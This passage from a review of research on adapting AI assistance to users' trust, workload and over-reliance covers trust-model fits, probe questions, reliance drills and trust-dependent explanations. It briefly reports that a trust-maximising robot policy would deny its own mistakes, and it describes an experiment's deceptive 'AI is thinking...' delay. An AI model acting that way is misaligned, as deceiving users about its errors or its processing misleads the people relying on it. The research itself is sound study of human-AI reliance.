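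Akash and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 196 people, each of whom played one mission at each transparency level. They had excluded another 25 people with response times of about 40 seconds or more. They did not use trust ratings to fit the model. An algorithm found the two-state model that best fit the recorded choices, and "high trust" is the state in which people usually agreed.

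In the fitted model, more information did not consistently raise trust. In most situations, high transparency was the level most likely to move a player from high trust to low, probably because the images exposed bad advice. High transparency was also the most likely to keep workload high, but medium transparency relieved high workload better than low transparency did, perhaps because a bare recommendation left players puzzling over what to do. In an earlier version of the model, reported in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Polson and colleagues, 2019), high transparency was always likely to increase workload.

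### Updating the estimate

After each choice, the system updates its probability for each hidden state:

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ *N*

Here *b*(*s*) is the old probability of state *s*, *a* is the action and the other current events, *o* is the observed behaviour, and *N* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum over the old states is the transition step, which predicts the player's state before they respond. The first factor then corrects this prediction using the observed behaviour.

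At the start of a mission, the fitted probability of high trust is 0.8714. A player with high trust disagrees with probability 0.0213, and a player with low trust disagrees with probability 0.9971. Leaving out the transition step, the probability of high trust after one disagreement is:

(0.8714 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.8714 × 0.0213 + 0.1286 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.13

So a single disagreement cuts the estimate from 87% to 13%. A single agreement would have raised it to more than 99.9%.

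Response times update the workload estimate in the same way. The model has a skewed curve of response times for each workload state, averaging 0.7 seconds for low workload and 3.0 seconds for high. The curves cross at about 1.2 seconds. A 3-second response raises the estimate of high workload from its starting value of 69% to about 99%, while a 1-second response lowers it only to about 58%, again leaving out the transition step. A slow response is much stronger evidence than a fast one, although at high transparency some of the delay is probably time spent looking at the seven images.

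### Does the model measure trust?

With these probabilities, the trust estimate does little more than record the player's last choice. In the model, a player with low trust disagrees with the robot 99.7% of the time, and a player with high trust agrees 97.9% of the time. The transition step carries very little information forward from earlier choices when the robot recommends heavy armour, because the model then gives the player at least a 91% chance of high trust, whatever their state was before. Someone who has just rejected three recommendations in a row would still begin the next heavy-armour decision with estimated trust above 91%.

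If trust is a belief that the robot will help, it should not jump because the robot has recommended different armour. Akash and colleagues attribute the jump to cautious players, who agree to heavy armour because wrongly agreeing adds only 4 seconds. Their model therefore counts caution as trust, and its trust estimate is better understood as a forecast of whether the player will agree with this particular recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers call trust inferred from behaviour "demonstrated trust", to distinguish it from a person's broader impression of a system. The forecast can still be useful, since a player who is about to accept risky advice may need to see the images, but it does not explain why they would accept it.

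Later models used hidden trust states in other tasks. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, studied drivers who could take over from an automated car. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied people supervising a robot that collected objects from shelves. In a hospital simulation, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people choose between letting a robot deliver medicine by itself and steering it themselves. The fitted models differ a great deal:

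| Task | Chance of high trust at the start | Reliance when trust is high | Reliance when trust is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour advice | 87% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Automated driving | 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Collecting objects, difficult cases | 82% | 94% | 43% |
| Delivering medicine to several rooms | 6% | 91% | 46% |

In the driving model, trust and reliance are almost the same. In the last two models, people with low trust still rely on the robot nearly half the time, so a single choice is weaker evidence of trust. A refusal multiplies the odds of low trust by 47 in the armour model but only by 6 in the delivery model, where the estimate depends more on the sequence of events. The starting values also range from 6% to 100%, so a designer could not use a model fitted to one task for another.

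Mangalindan and colleagues checked their estimates against participants' own trust ratings, which they had not used to fit the models. In both studies, the median estimate rose with the rating. This is better evidence that the hidden state reflects an attitude, but group medians do not show that the estimate is accurate for any one person. Ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which people learned whether an AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials. Some people may not have changed their minds, while others may have made a small adjustment they did not bother to report.

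### Choosing between speed and accuracy

In the armour game, the designer sets the policy's priorities with a weight, ζ:

*R* = ζ*R*T + (1 − ζ)*R*W

*R*T is the expected penalty for time lost through the choice of armour, and *R*W is the expected penalty for time spent deciding, both in seconds. When ζ is 0.50, a second counts the same in both penalties, which matches the players' goal of finishing quickly. A second lost through the choice of armour counts about 10 times as much as a second spent deciding when ζ is 0.91, and 19 times as much when ζ is 0.95. A designer would choose a high ζ where a wrong decision is much worse than a slow one.

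The system then calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward from showing a given level of transparency to a player in a given state, including the effect on later buildings. It does not know the state, so it averages *Q* over its current probabilities and picks the level with the highest result:

*a*\* = argmax Σ *b*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Solving a POMDP exactly can take far too long, so Akash and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the player's state will be fully known after the next step. Under this assumption, there is no benefit in choosing an action to learn about the player, so the method would never select a probe question.

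At ζ = 0.50, the policy never shows the thermal images, because the extra response time outweighs their value. It mostly uses the sensor bar. With light-armour advice, the bar appears when trust and workload are both likely to be high. If the previous recommendation was right, the bar also appears at lower estimated trust, since a recent success makes overtrust more likely. With heavy-armour advice, where wrongly agreeing does little harm, the policy acts to increase trust.

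At ζ = 0.91 and 0.95, the system shows the images when trust is very likely to be high. *Adjust for Trust* instead gave supporting explanations to people whose trust was low. The two approaches are compatible because an argument for the advice can persuade someone inclined to reject good advice, while raw evidence, such as the images, can help someone inclined to accept bad advice.

### What the adaptive policies achieved

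Akash and colleagues tested the policies on new players. In the first experiment, 100 people each played one mission with fixed high transparency, one with the policy for ζ = 0.50 and one with the policy for ζ = 0.95. In the second, 97 people played with the policy for ζ = 0.91, fixed medium transparency and fixed high transparency. The results for fixed low transparency came from the original 196 people, so comparisons with fixed low transparency are between different groups of people.

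Among the fixed settings, high transparency led to the best armour decisions and the slowest responses. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both decision quality and speed. The more weight a policy gave to correct decisions, the closer its results were to those of fixed high transparency. The policy for ζ = 0.91 produced better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. None of the adaptive policies beat the fixed settings on both speed and decision quality.

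This is useful to a designer who wants to set a particular balance, but it is weak evidence for personalisation. Tossing a coin before each building to choose between low and high transparency would probably also give results between the two. To find out whether the trust and workload estimates helped, the researchers needed to show other players the same amount of information at moments unrelated to those estimates. They could also have tested a rule that showed the images with every light-armour recommendation. The game's penalties suggest that this rule would provide much of the benefit without using any information about the player.

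The measures also leave the effect on reliance unclear. Akash and colleagues reported total time lost through armour choices and total response time. We cannot tell from these totals whether players followed wrong advice less often, rejected right advice less often, or both.

### Limits of the method

Akash and colleagues assumed that everyone's trust and workload change in the same way. They fitted their model to missions with constant transparency, but their policies sometimes changed transparency rapidly from one building to the next. The model would not capture any effect of this switching itself on trust or workload. They also assumed that trust and workload do not influence each other, although someone who distrusts the robot may well work harder to check it.

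The bigger obstacle for an everyday assistant is that chat logs seldom record whether the last recommendation was right, which is one of the main inputs to the trust estimate. In the game, the player finds this out on entering the building.

The driving study removed one of these assumptions by letting trust and workload affect each other. It varied transparency by showing or hiding coloured boxes around cars and pedestrians, and it inferred workload from where drivers looked. The boxes tended to increase both trust and workload. The resulting policy generally hid the boxes when the car was driving well and the scene was simple. However, the model used data from only ten people, and the researchers had not yet tested the policy on drivers.

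That study also had a different goal, which was to calibrate trust directly. The policy earned a point when trust matched the car's reliability and lost one when it did not. "Reliability" meant how far before the stop line the car stopped, which is closer to driving style than to correctness. The policy showed the boxes whenever reliability was low, even though in the fitted model they helped to keep trust high in those conditions, which the reward penalised. Akash and colleagues justify this by saying that the boxes help drivers make informed decisions, but the reward does not measure the quality of those decisions.

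A policy that aimed only to maximise trust would do worse. In the medicine-delivery study, the robot gave one of four kinds of message after a failure. When trust was already high, it stayed high 88% of the time after the robot denied making a mistake, 83% after a short explanation, 74% after a long one and 67% after an apology and a promise. A long explanation was the most likely to restore low trust, but did so only 10% of the time. A trust-maximising robot would therefore deny its mistakes to people who trusted it, although Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

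Judged by scores alone, participants who trusted the robot enough to let it deliver by itself were relying on it too much. An unaided delivery earned 50 points if it succeeded, which it did 75% of the time, and lost 100 if it failed, for an average of 12.5 points. Steering the robot by hand always earned 30.

### Adaptive systems that beat their baselines

Two later systems did better than the alternatives they were compared with. In the object-collecting study, the robot could try to pick up an object or ask its human supervisor for help. Under the trust-aware policy, it asked for help with a difficult object unless the estimated probability of high trust was above about 73%. The baseline policy ignored trust and never asked. When 18 new people worked with both, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the baseline.

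The baseline makes this result hard to interpret. The researchers estimated that a difficult object was worth an average of 1.02 points if the robot tried to collect it and 1 point if it asked for help. By these estimates, a robot that always asked for help with difficult objects would have been nearly as good a baseline, and comparing against it would have separated the benefit of estimating trust from the benefit of asking more often. The model's estimates for people with low trust were also uncertain because they were based on few observations. One estimated probability had a standard error of 0.56, which makes it practically meaningless.

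Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel (2026), in *Balancing the Mental Load*, adapted the amount of information directly. In their game, an AI agent told the player which wires to cut to defuse a bomb, and the player had to remember them. The hidden state was the number of wires the player could hold in memory, from 3 to 10, which the agent inferred only from whether the player remembered the wires correctly. The agent earned 100 points for giving exactly that number of wires, lost 50 for giving too many and lost 10 for giving too few.

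The researchers assigned 40 people to each of three agents. One followed a simple rule, adding a wire after every correct answer and removing one after two consecutive failures. Another used a POMDP based on published research about memory, practice, stress and fatigue. The third used the same POMDP, adjusted using data from people who played with the first two agents. Players made significantly fewer errors with either POMDP than with the rule, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly. The POMDP agents did worse than the rule at first but overtook it about halfway through the 12 rounds.

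This is a stronger result than the one in the armour game, because people made fewer mistakes without getting an easier task on average. But the simple rule was easy to beat, because it keeps adding wires until the player fails. Adjusting the POMDP to player data did not improve results significantly. Van Sinttruije and colleagues suggest that the original model was already broad enough for most people, or that the adjusted one fitted its data too closely. The experiment tested memory for correct instructions, so it does not show whether people can recognise wrong advice.

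### Fitting a model to one person

All these policies started from a model of people in general, which can misdescribe individuals. Biswas and colleagues give an example in which, after feedback, people's ratings of the AI changed on average by about half the amount given by a statistical benchmark. But among the ratings that changed, the average change was about 95% of the benchmark. A model that applied the overall average to everyone would be wrong about both the ratings that changed and those that didn't.

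One approach is to sort people into types. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) cites earlier work that found three: rational decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. A system needs some history before it can recognise a person's type, so *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) investigates whether personal traits could predict it in advance. Another approach is to use the same form of model for everyone but estimate its parameters separately for each user. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models trust as a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 and updates the distribution's parameters from each person's history with the robot. Each participant had 100 interactions in a fairly short time, so it is unclear how well the method would work over months.

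The most detailed individual models come from Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people drove a simulated automated car through a city with construction zones, and reported their trust, perceived risk and workload at intersections. For each driver, the model predicts trust one second ahead:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

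Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *a* determines how much of the present trust carries over, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* allows for a steady trend. Risk and workload have equations of the same form. Each driver has a personal threshold for each of the three, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. With three values for each equation and three thresholds, the model has only 12 numbers, which can be estimated from about eight minutes of driving.

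The thresholds are the main advance over a shared model. Suppose two drivers both report trust of 0.6, but one has a threshold of 0.3 and the other 0.7. The first will use the automation, and the second will not unless risk or workload leads them to. The two drivers would therefore need different treatment.

The models described past behaviour better than they predicted new behaviour. For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model correctly classified more than 80% of the drive as automated or manual. Jeevanandam and Jain took the seven drivers whose models fitted best, refitted each model to the first half of the drive and tested it on the second. The models were more than 80% accurate for four drivers, but 67%, 41% and 36% accurate for the other three. For one of those three, reported workload had not changed in the first half, so the model could not learn what would change it.

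Even the high figures should be interpreted cautiously, because a driver who never switches the automation off is easy to predict. The results for one driver are more encouraging, because the model correctly predicted all three takeovers in the second half. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet used their models to adjust transparency. Their simulated car never made a mistake, so the models cannot distinguish a driver who relies on the automation because it is working from one who would keep relying on it after it failed.

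## Testing whether a user over-relies and changing the assistance

A system can find out how a user responds to its mistakes by giving some wrong advice on purpose. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) does this with probe questions, which have a known answer but come with a wrong recommendation from the AI. The system uses a few probes to classify the user as an over-relier or not, then shows advice before the user answers, afterwards, or not at all. Unlike a trust estimate based on ordinary choices, a probe directly tests whether someone follows bad advice.

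### The task and the policy

Participants played a doctor trying to treat as many sick aliens as possible in a 20-minute shift. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that treated fewer of the symptoms scored 0.5, and any other scored 0. One clock counted down the shift, and another showed a suggested time of one minute per patient. Participants got no feedback on their answers during the shift.

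The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so someone who always followed it would score about 0.7 per patient. Its advice appeared either alongside the puzzle or only after participants had committed to an answer, which they could then change.

To decide who should see what, Swaroop and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment of theirs with the same kind of puzzle, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). For each combination of user, difficulty and AI certainty, they chose the form of help that had led to the most accurate answers, and used speed to break ties. This produced the following policy:

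| User | AI's certainty | Easy puzzle | Hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-relier | Certain | Advice first | Advice first |
| Over-relier | Uncertain | No advice | No advice |
| Other users | Certain | Advice afterwards | Advice first |
| Other users | Uncertain | Advice first | Advice first |

Users who over-rely on the AI get no advice when it is uncertain, because they would probably copy its mistakes. More careful users can still benefit from a wrong recommendation, since they solve part of the puzzle by checking it.

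### Experiment 1: do probes identify over-reliers?

In the first experiment, 147 people got a mixture of all three forms of help for ten minutes, with a probe on every fourth puzzle. Each person's probes were either all easy or all hard, and their advice came either always first or always afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues measured how often each person gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was not the best, and called the half with the higher rates over-reliers.

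Easy probes separated the groups better than hard ones, because almost anyone might accept wrong advice on a hard puzzle. The timing of the advice made no significant difference, though easy probes with advice afterwards did slightly better than the rest. After two probes of this kind, about six minutes in, a statistical model put 92% of people in the correct group, compared with 50% expected by chance. Adding response time, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the prediction. An ordinary log or a sign-up questionnaire could provide these kinds of data, so the result strongly supports testing people directly.

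The 92% is probably too optimistic, however. Each kind of probe went to only about 37 people, a quarter of the participants, and Swaroop and colleagues don't describe testing the model on new people. They also calculated over-reliance from all the puzzles in the first ten minutes, which would include the probes. At the participants' average pace, roughly half of the bad advice they saw in that time came from probes, so the over-reliance measure was partly based on the same responses used to predict it.

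Two probes are also too few to tell the groups apart reliably unless the groups behave very differently. In the second half of this experiment, careful users followed wrong advice 22% of the time. If they followed probes at the same rate, 39% of them would follow at least one of two (1 − 0.78²) and might look like over-reliers. Easy probes reduce this problem because careful users seldom follow them.

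### Experiment 2: does changing the help improve decisions?

The second experiment, with 526 new people, used two easy probes with advice afterwards. Once a participant had answered both, the system switched to one of four policies: the personalised one, a swapped version that gave each group the other's policy, advice first on every puzzle, or a random choice of help. The table shows the average time per puzzle and the average score per puzzle relative to the AI's.

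| Policy | Over-reliers | Careful users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03, 32.5 s | +0.05, 50.6 s | +0.04, 42.2 s |
| Swapped | −0.03, 37.5 s | +0.08, 39.8 s | +0.03, 38.7 s |
| Advice always first | −0.03, 31.0 s | +0.09, 43.5 s | +0.04, 38.1 s |
| Random | −0.10, 39.1 s | +0.09, 48.6 s | 0.00, 44.1 s |

Personalisation clearly helped over-reliers. With it, they scored 0.03 above the AI, whereas under the other policies they scored between 0.03 and 0.10 below it. But there was no significant gain across all participants, and the average score was the same as when everyone saw the advice first. Careful users were significantly slower under their personalised policy than under the swapped policy or with advice always first. They also scored slightly lower, though this could easily be due to chance.

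Under the swapped policy, careful users got the over-reliers' policy, which withholds advice when the AI is uncertain, and they did well. Together, they and the over-reliers who got the same policy averaged about 0.06 above the AI and 36 seconds per puzzle. This is at least as good as the personalised policy, and giving everyone this policy would require no probes or classification. The benefit therefore seems to have come from withholding wrong advice rather than from treating the two groups differently.

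### Early habits

To find out why careful users did no better with a policy designed for them, Swaroop and colleagues looked at how often those users followed plainly wrong advice in the second half of the shift. They followed it 41% of the time under the personalised policy and 18% under random help. Some still checked the advice, but others copied it, and others ignored it and solved every puzzle from scratch, which was slow.

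Part of the gap may come from when the advice appeared. The personalised policy always showed careful users the wrong recommendations before they answered, while random help showed about half of them afterwards. A comparison with the first experiment avoids this problem. In that experiment, careful users switched to the same personalised policy after ten minutes of mixed help instead of about six, and they followed wrong advice only 22% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the extra time with mixed help taught people to check the AI's answers. This is plausible but unproven, because the analysis was exploratory and the two experiments classified people differently.

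If it is right, any system that adapts quickly may misjudge its users, because it measures their habits under one kind of help and then changes the help, which may change the habits. Someone it correctly classified as careful after six minutes might be copying wrong answers after fifteen, and the system would keep showing them wrong answers because it still classes them as careful. A designer could reduce this risk by giving new users mixed help for longer, including some tasks where they must answer first, and by testing them again after each change of assistance policy. Swaroop and colleagues also suggest including the help a person has already received in the model that chooses what to show next.

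Protecting people from errors can also lead them to stop checking. Careful users under the swapped policy never saw plainly wrong advice after the switch. They followed second-best recommendations 61% of the time, compared with 51% under the personalised policy, and rated the AI as much more helpful. This was a sensible response to an AI that had become more reliable, but it could lead them to follow a mistake if the system failed to withhold one.

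### Uncertain does not mean wrong

The experiments gave the policy an advantage that no real assistant has. Swaroop and colleagues defined the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, and as certain whenever the recommendation was best or second-best. Under "no advice when uncertain", over-reliers therefore saw every good recommendation and no plainly wrong ones.

A real model is often right even when it is uncertain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI had low confidence on 122 items but answered 46 of them (38%) correctly. An assistant that withheld its answers to all 122 would keep people from following 76 wrong answers, but also 46 right ones. Models can also be confident and wrong, and users who over-rely would still see those mistakes. Nobody knows how much of the gain in the alien clinic would remain with both kinds of error.

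Even a perfect measure of certainty would not settle when to show advice, because people may do worse with it or may not need it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the value of showing advice on a case *x* as the reduction in people's expected errors:

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

Here *r*₀ is the chance that a person gets the case wrong without the advice, and *r*₁ is the chance with it. The system should show the advice only when the difference is positive. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated both chances from records of different people judging the same cases with and without help.

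One task was to spot fraudulent emails. People classified about 79% of emails correctly without AI advice and 76% when they saw advice on every email. With a policy based on the estimated value of showing advice, accuracy reached about 81% when it was allowed to show advice on around 30% of emails. Showing advice on the emails that were hardest to classify never did better than showing none, because advice does not necessarily help with hard cases. However, the value-based policy models an average person, so a system cannot yet use it to decide which individuals to treat differently.

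Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that advised every time. The researchers told the other group that their AI would advise only when advice was likely to be useful, then had the AI withhold advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of the first six. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice that differed from each person's initial answer.

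Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, acceptance of this later advice was 38.2% with the AI that always advised and 53.3% with the selective one. Among the rest, it was 73.4% with the AI that always advised and 68.1% with the selective one, a difference that was not significant by itself. The self-rated experts' greater acceptance was harmless because all the advice was sound. A selective assistant that is sometimes wrong could lead the same people to accept more of its errors, especially if it has told them that it speaks only when it has something useful to add.

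### What a probe misses

Splitting a group at the median always labels about half of its members over-reliers, even if all of them are cautious, so whether someone counts as an over-relier depends on who else took part. A fixed standard would make more sense for deciding who needs protection, such as following more than one in five wrong recommendations that the person could have recognised as wrong.

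Probes also detect over-reliance but not under-reliance. Someone who ignores all of the AI's recommendations will pass every probe, so the system will group them with people who check each answer. To detect under-reliance, the system would need to give correct advice on questions that people often get wrong by themselves, and check whether the user accepts it. This requires questions with known answers but no deception.

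Personality tests are not a good substitute. In the first experiment, over-reliers scored lower on openness and on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). Neither difference was significant in the second experiment, where over-reliers instead scored as more agreeable and less neurotic. They also scored lower on willingness to consider other opinions, which the first experiment had not measured. A person's tendency to over-rely may depend on the task and even the day, although it was stable within a single session in the earlier *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* experiment.

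### When deliberately wrong advice is acceptable

A wrong prescription harms nobody in the alien clinic, but it might at work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for running such tests safely. A reliance drill secretly adds a mistake to an AI's output to see whether the user notices, much like the fake scam emails companies send to their own staff. The mistake must be one the person would have avoided without the AI, since otherwise the drill measures lack of knowledge instead of over-reliance.

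Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI to draft replies to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI adds a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send the email, the system blocks it and immediately tells the doctor about the error. Afterwards, the organisers check for harm and explain the purpose of the drill, partly to keep doctors from becoming so suspicious that they reject good advice. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent.

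Hunter and colleagues would not run drills on live work where decisions are rushed or irreversible and nothing would stop a mistake in time. For nuclear command and control, for example, they would run drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that constant testing may make staff anxious or drive them to use unmonitored AI tools. Their paper outlines a trial with about 150 medical students but reports no results, so it is unknown whether drills reduce over-reliance.

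A probe therefore seems acceptable when the system knows the right answer, can stop the wrong one from taking effect and corrects it immediately, and when users have agreed in advance to be tested. A consumer chatbot seldom meets these conditions. If it gives someone a false answer about a medicine, it cannot stop them from acting on it after they close the window. An assistant with long-term memory would also have to avoid storing the false answer, or it might repeat it as fact months later.

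Safe probes may be too rare to allow quick personalisation. With one probe per thousand emails, two probes would take about 2,000 emails. A doctor who sends 20 a day would need 100 working days, and by then the AI and the doctor's habits may both have changed.

An assistant could test for over-reliance using its own genuine mistakes. When a later correction shows that an answer was wrong, the assistant can check whether the user acted on it. This involves no deception, but it is slow and misses errors that nobody discovers. Another option is a practice session in which users know that some of the advice will be wrong. People are likely to be more alert in such a session than in ordinary use, so it would show whether they can catch mistakes rather than whether they usually do. The assistant could also ask users to answer first on a few real tasks, then record whether they switch to its answer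 and whether the switch was right.

### Learning the best form of help by trial

Some systems skip the classification and try different forms of help to learn which works. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for each person separately with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and increasingly favours those that have worked in similar situations. For a new question, one version found the most similar questions the person had already answered, calculated the person's error rate on them with each form of help, and chose the form with the lowest rate. It also left some room to try forms it had little data on.

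The researchers tested this version on 80 people. They designed an image-labelling task so that different forms of help would be best for different animals, and there it led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed policy. On exam questions, personalised help was better than no help but no better than always showing a language model's answer, since most participants did better with the model. Only five people tried each method in the image task, and only ten in the exam task. The algorithm also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right.

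Offline reinforcement learning avoids experimenting on each new user by learning a policy from past records. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first collected data from 142 people who chose exercise plans for fictional clients. Their system gave no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both only if the person asked. It learned the value *Q* of giving help *a* in situation *s* by repeatedly applying this update:

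*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The reward *r* is for a correct answer, either now or in a later test without help. The next situation is *s*′, α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Buçinca and colleagues set γ to 0 to maximise immediate accuracy, so any effect of current help on later decisions did not count. They set it to 0.99 to maximise learning.

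In two tests, on 316 and 964 new people, the accuracy policy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger test, it also led to better decisions than showing only explanations or choosing help at random. In the first test but not the second, people with a low need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy. As in the alien clinic, the system had information on whether the AI was right, and the accuracy policy worked largely by withholding advice when the AI was wrong.

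Letting people ask for advice avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. In Buçinca and colleagues' first data set, people with a low need for cognition opened optional advice 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Giacchetta and colleagues found that people judging emails followed 96% of the advice they requested, compared with 85% of the advice a policy chose to show them. A system that waits for requests may therefore leave some people without useful advice, while those who do ask may be too ready to accept it.

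A policy could also plan for how help affects a person's later behaviour, which would address the problem of early habits. In the simulation in *When not to help* (2025), frequent advice made simulated users less engaged and less likely to follow advice when they needed it. A planner that accounted for this effect withheld advice in familiar situations. Its users made 91% of their decisions correctly, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

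## Changing explanations as a user's trust rises and falls

Probe questions and hidden-state models infer how a person treats an assistant from the person's behaviour, but an assistant can also ask the person directly. In *Adjust for Trust* (final version 2026), Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason had people rate their trust in an AI adviser from 0 to 10 after every problem. The latest rating determined what the adviser showed with its next answer. Below 5, it added reasons why the answer was right. Above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. From 5 to 8, it gave only the answer and a confidence score.

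### Design and baseline

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI, based on all their experience with it so far.

Lay people with a university degree answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. Without advice, the lay people got 67% right and the doctors 74%. Srinivasan and Thomason simulated the AI adviser to control its accuracy. The main version was right 71% of the time and its confidence scores were accurate. On the science questions, they also tried an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Their measures of over-reliance and under-reliance count only the problems where the person's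 first answer differed from the AI's.

Before any adaptation was tried, doctors' mistakes varied with their trust. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Even when their trust was not low, they rejected a larger share of right diagnoses than they accepted of wrong ones.

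Across the three settings, trust ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. These figures overstate how well trust predicts switching, because the researchers pooled all the decisions made at each trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between people and between problems. Pooling also mixes people who are generally trusting with people whose trust has just gone up.

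### Reasons for and reasons against

GPT-4o wrote the explanations in advance. A supporting explanation gave reasons for the AI's answer in three or four sentences, whether or not the answer was right. A counter-explanation still recommended the answer but included one or two reasons to doubt it. For a seven-year-old boy with a hoarse voice, the counter-explanation gave acute laryngitis as the diagnosis but added that pain around the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. Laryngitis was correct, so a counter-explanation can also give users reasons to doubt good advice.

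| Added to the advice | When | Change in mistakes | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance down 13% to 31% | Up 10% to 19% |
| Counter-explanation | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance down 10% to 23% | Up 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover the three settings and compare people at the same level of trust with and without the explanations. The paper does not specify whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. Neither gain was fully offset by an increase in the opposite mistake, as the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 9% to 38% with supporting explanations and by 19% to 36% with counter-explanations. In a further experiment, the same people received supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. Across all disagreements, both lay people and doctors made more accurate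 decisions with this combination than with either kind alone.

Comparing people at the same level of trust can be misleading, because an explanation can change the rating that follows it. If supporting explanations quickly win over the people who are easiest to persuade, those still below 5 are a more stubborn group than those below 5 who never saw an explanation. Comparing all disagreements, whatever the trust rating, avoids this problem. The results of that comparison nearly always pointed the same way, but the researchers did not test them for significance.

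### Why explaining every answer did worse

Other groups saw an explanation with every answer. Doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw supporting explanations than when they saw none. On the science questions with the well-calibrated adviser, people with low trust rejected even more good advice when every answer came with an explanation than when none did.

The likely reason is that an adviser that is wrong 29% of the time will give about nine plausible arguments for wrong answers over 30 problems, and these participants found out each time that the argument had misled them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people then stopped believing the explanations, which would leave the adviser no way to persuade them when their trust was low. People with higher trust, by contrast, already tend to accept the advice, and a good argument for a wrong answer makes them more likely to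 accept it.

Constant counter-explanations also helped less than occasional ones. When the adviser was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. Perhaps people stop reading a warning that appears every time.

Showing explanations only when needed also means showing fewer of them, and the experiments do not separate the effects of timing and number. As with the armour game, they lack a comparison group that sees the same number of explanations at moments unrelated to trust. A rule that adds a counter-explanation whenever the AI's confidence is low, regardless of the user's trust, would also be worth testing. It might have done just as well, since the main adviser's confidence was accurate.

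### Forced pauses

An adviser can also slow people down without telling them anything new. In a fourth experiment, on the science questions, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their final decision. They made fewer reliance mistakes and more accurate decisions, so some over-reliance probably comes from deciding too quickly.

People whose trust was below 5 saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer appeared. The message was deceptive, because the adviser did no extra work, and it improved neither reliance nor accuracy.

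The supporting explanations came with a compulsory 15-second wait so that people would read them. Given the pause result, the wait itself may account for some of their benefit. The failure of the "thinking" message does not rule this out, because that delay came before people had any advice to consider.

Cognitive forcing techniques interrupt quick judgements, for example by forcing a pause or by asking people to answer before they see the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the techniques that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. Forcing pauses only when trust is very high would at least spare other users this frustration. But cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such techniques failed to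 reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### With a real language model

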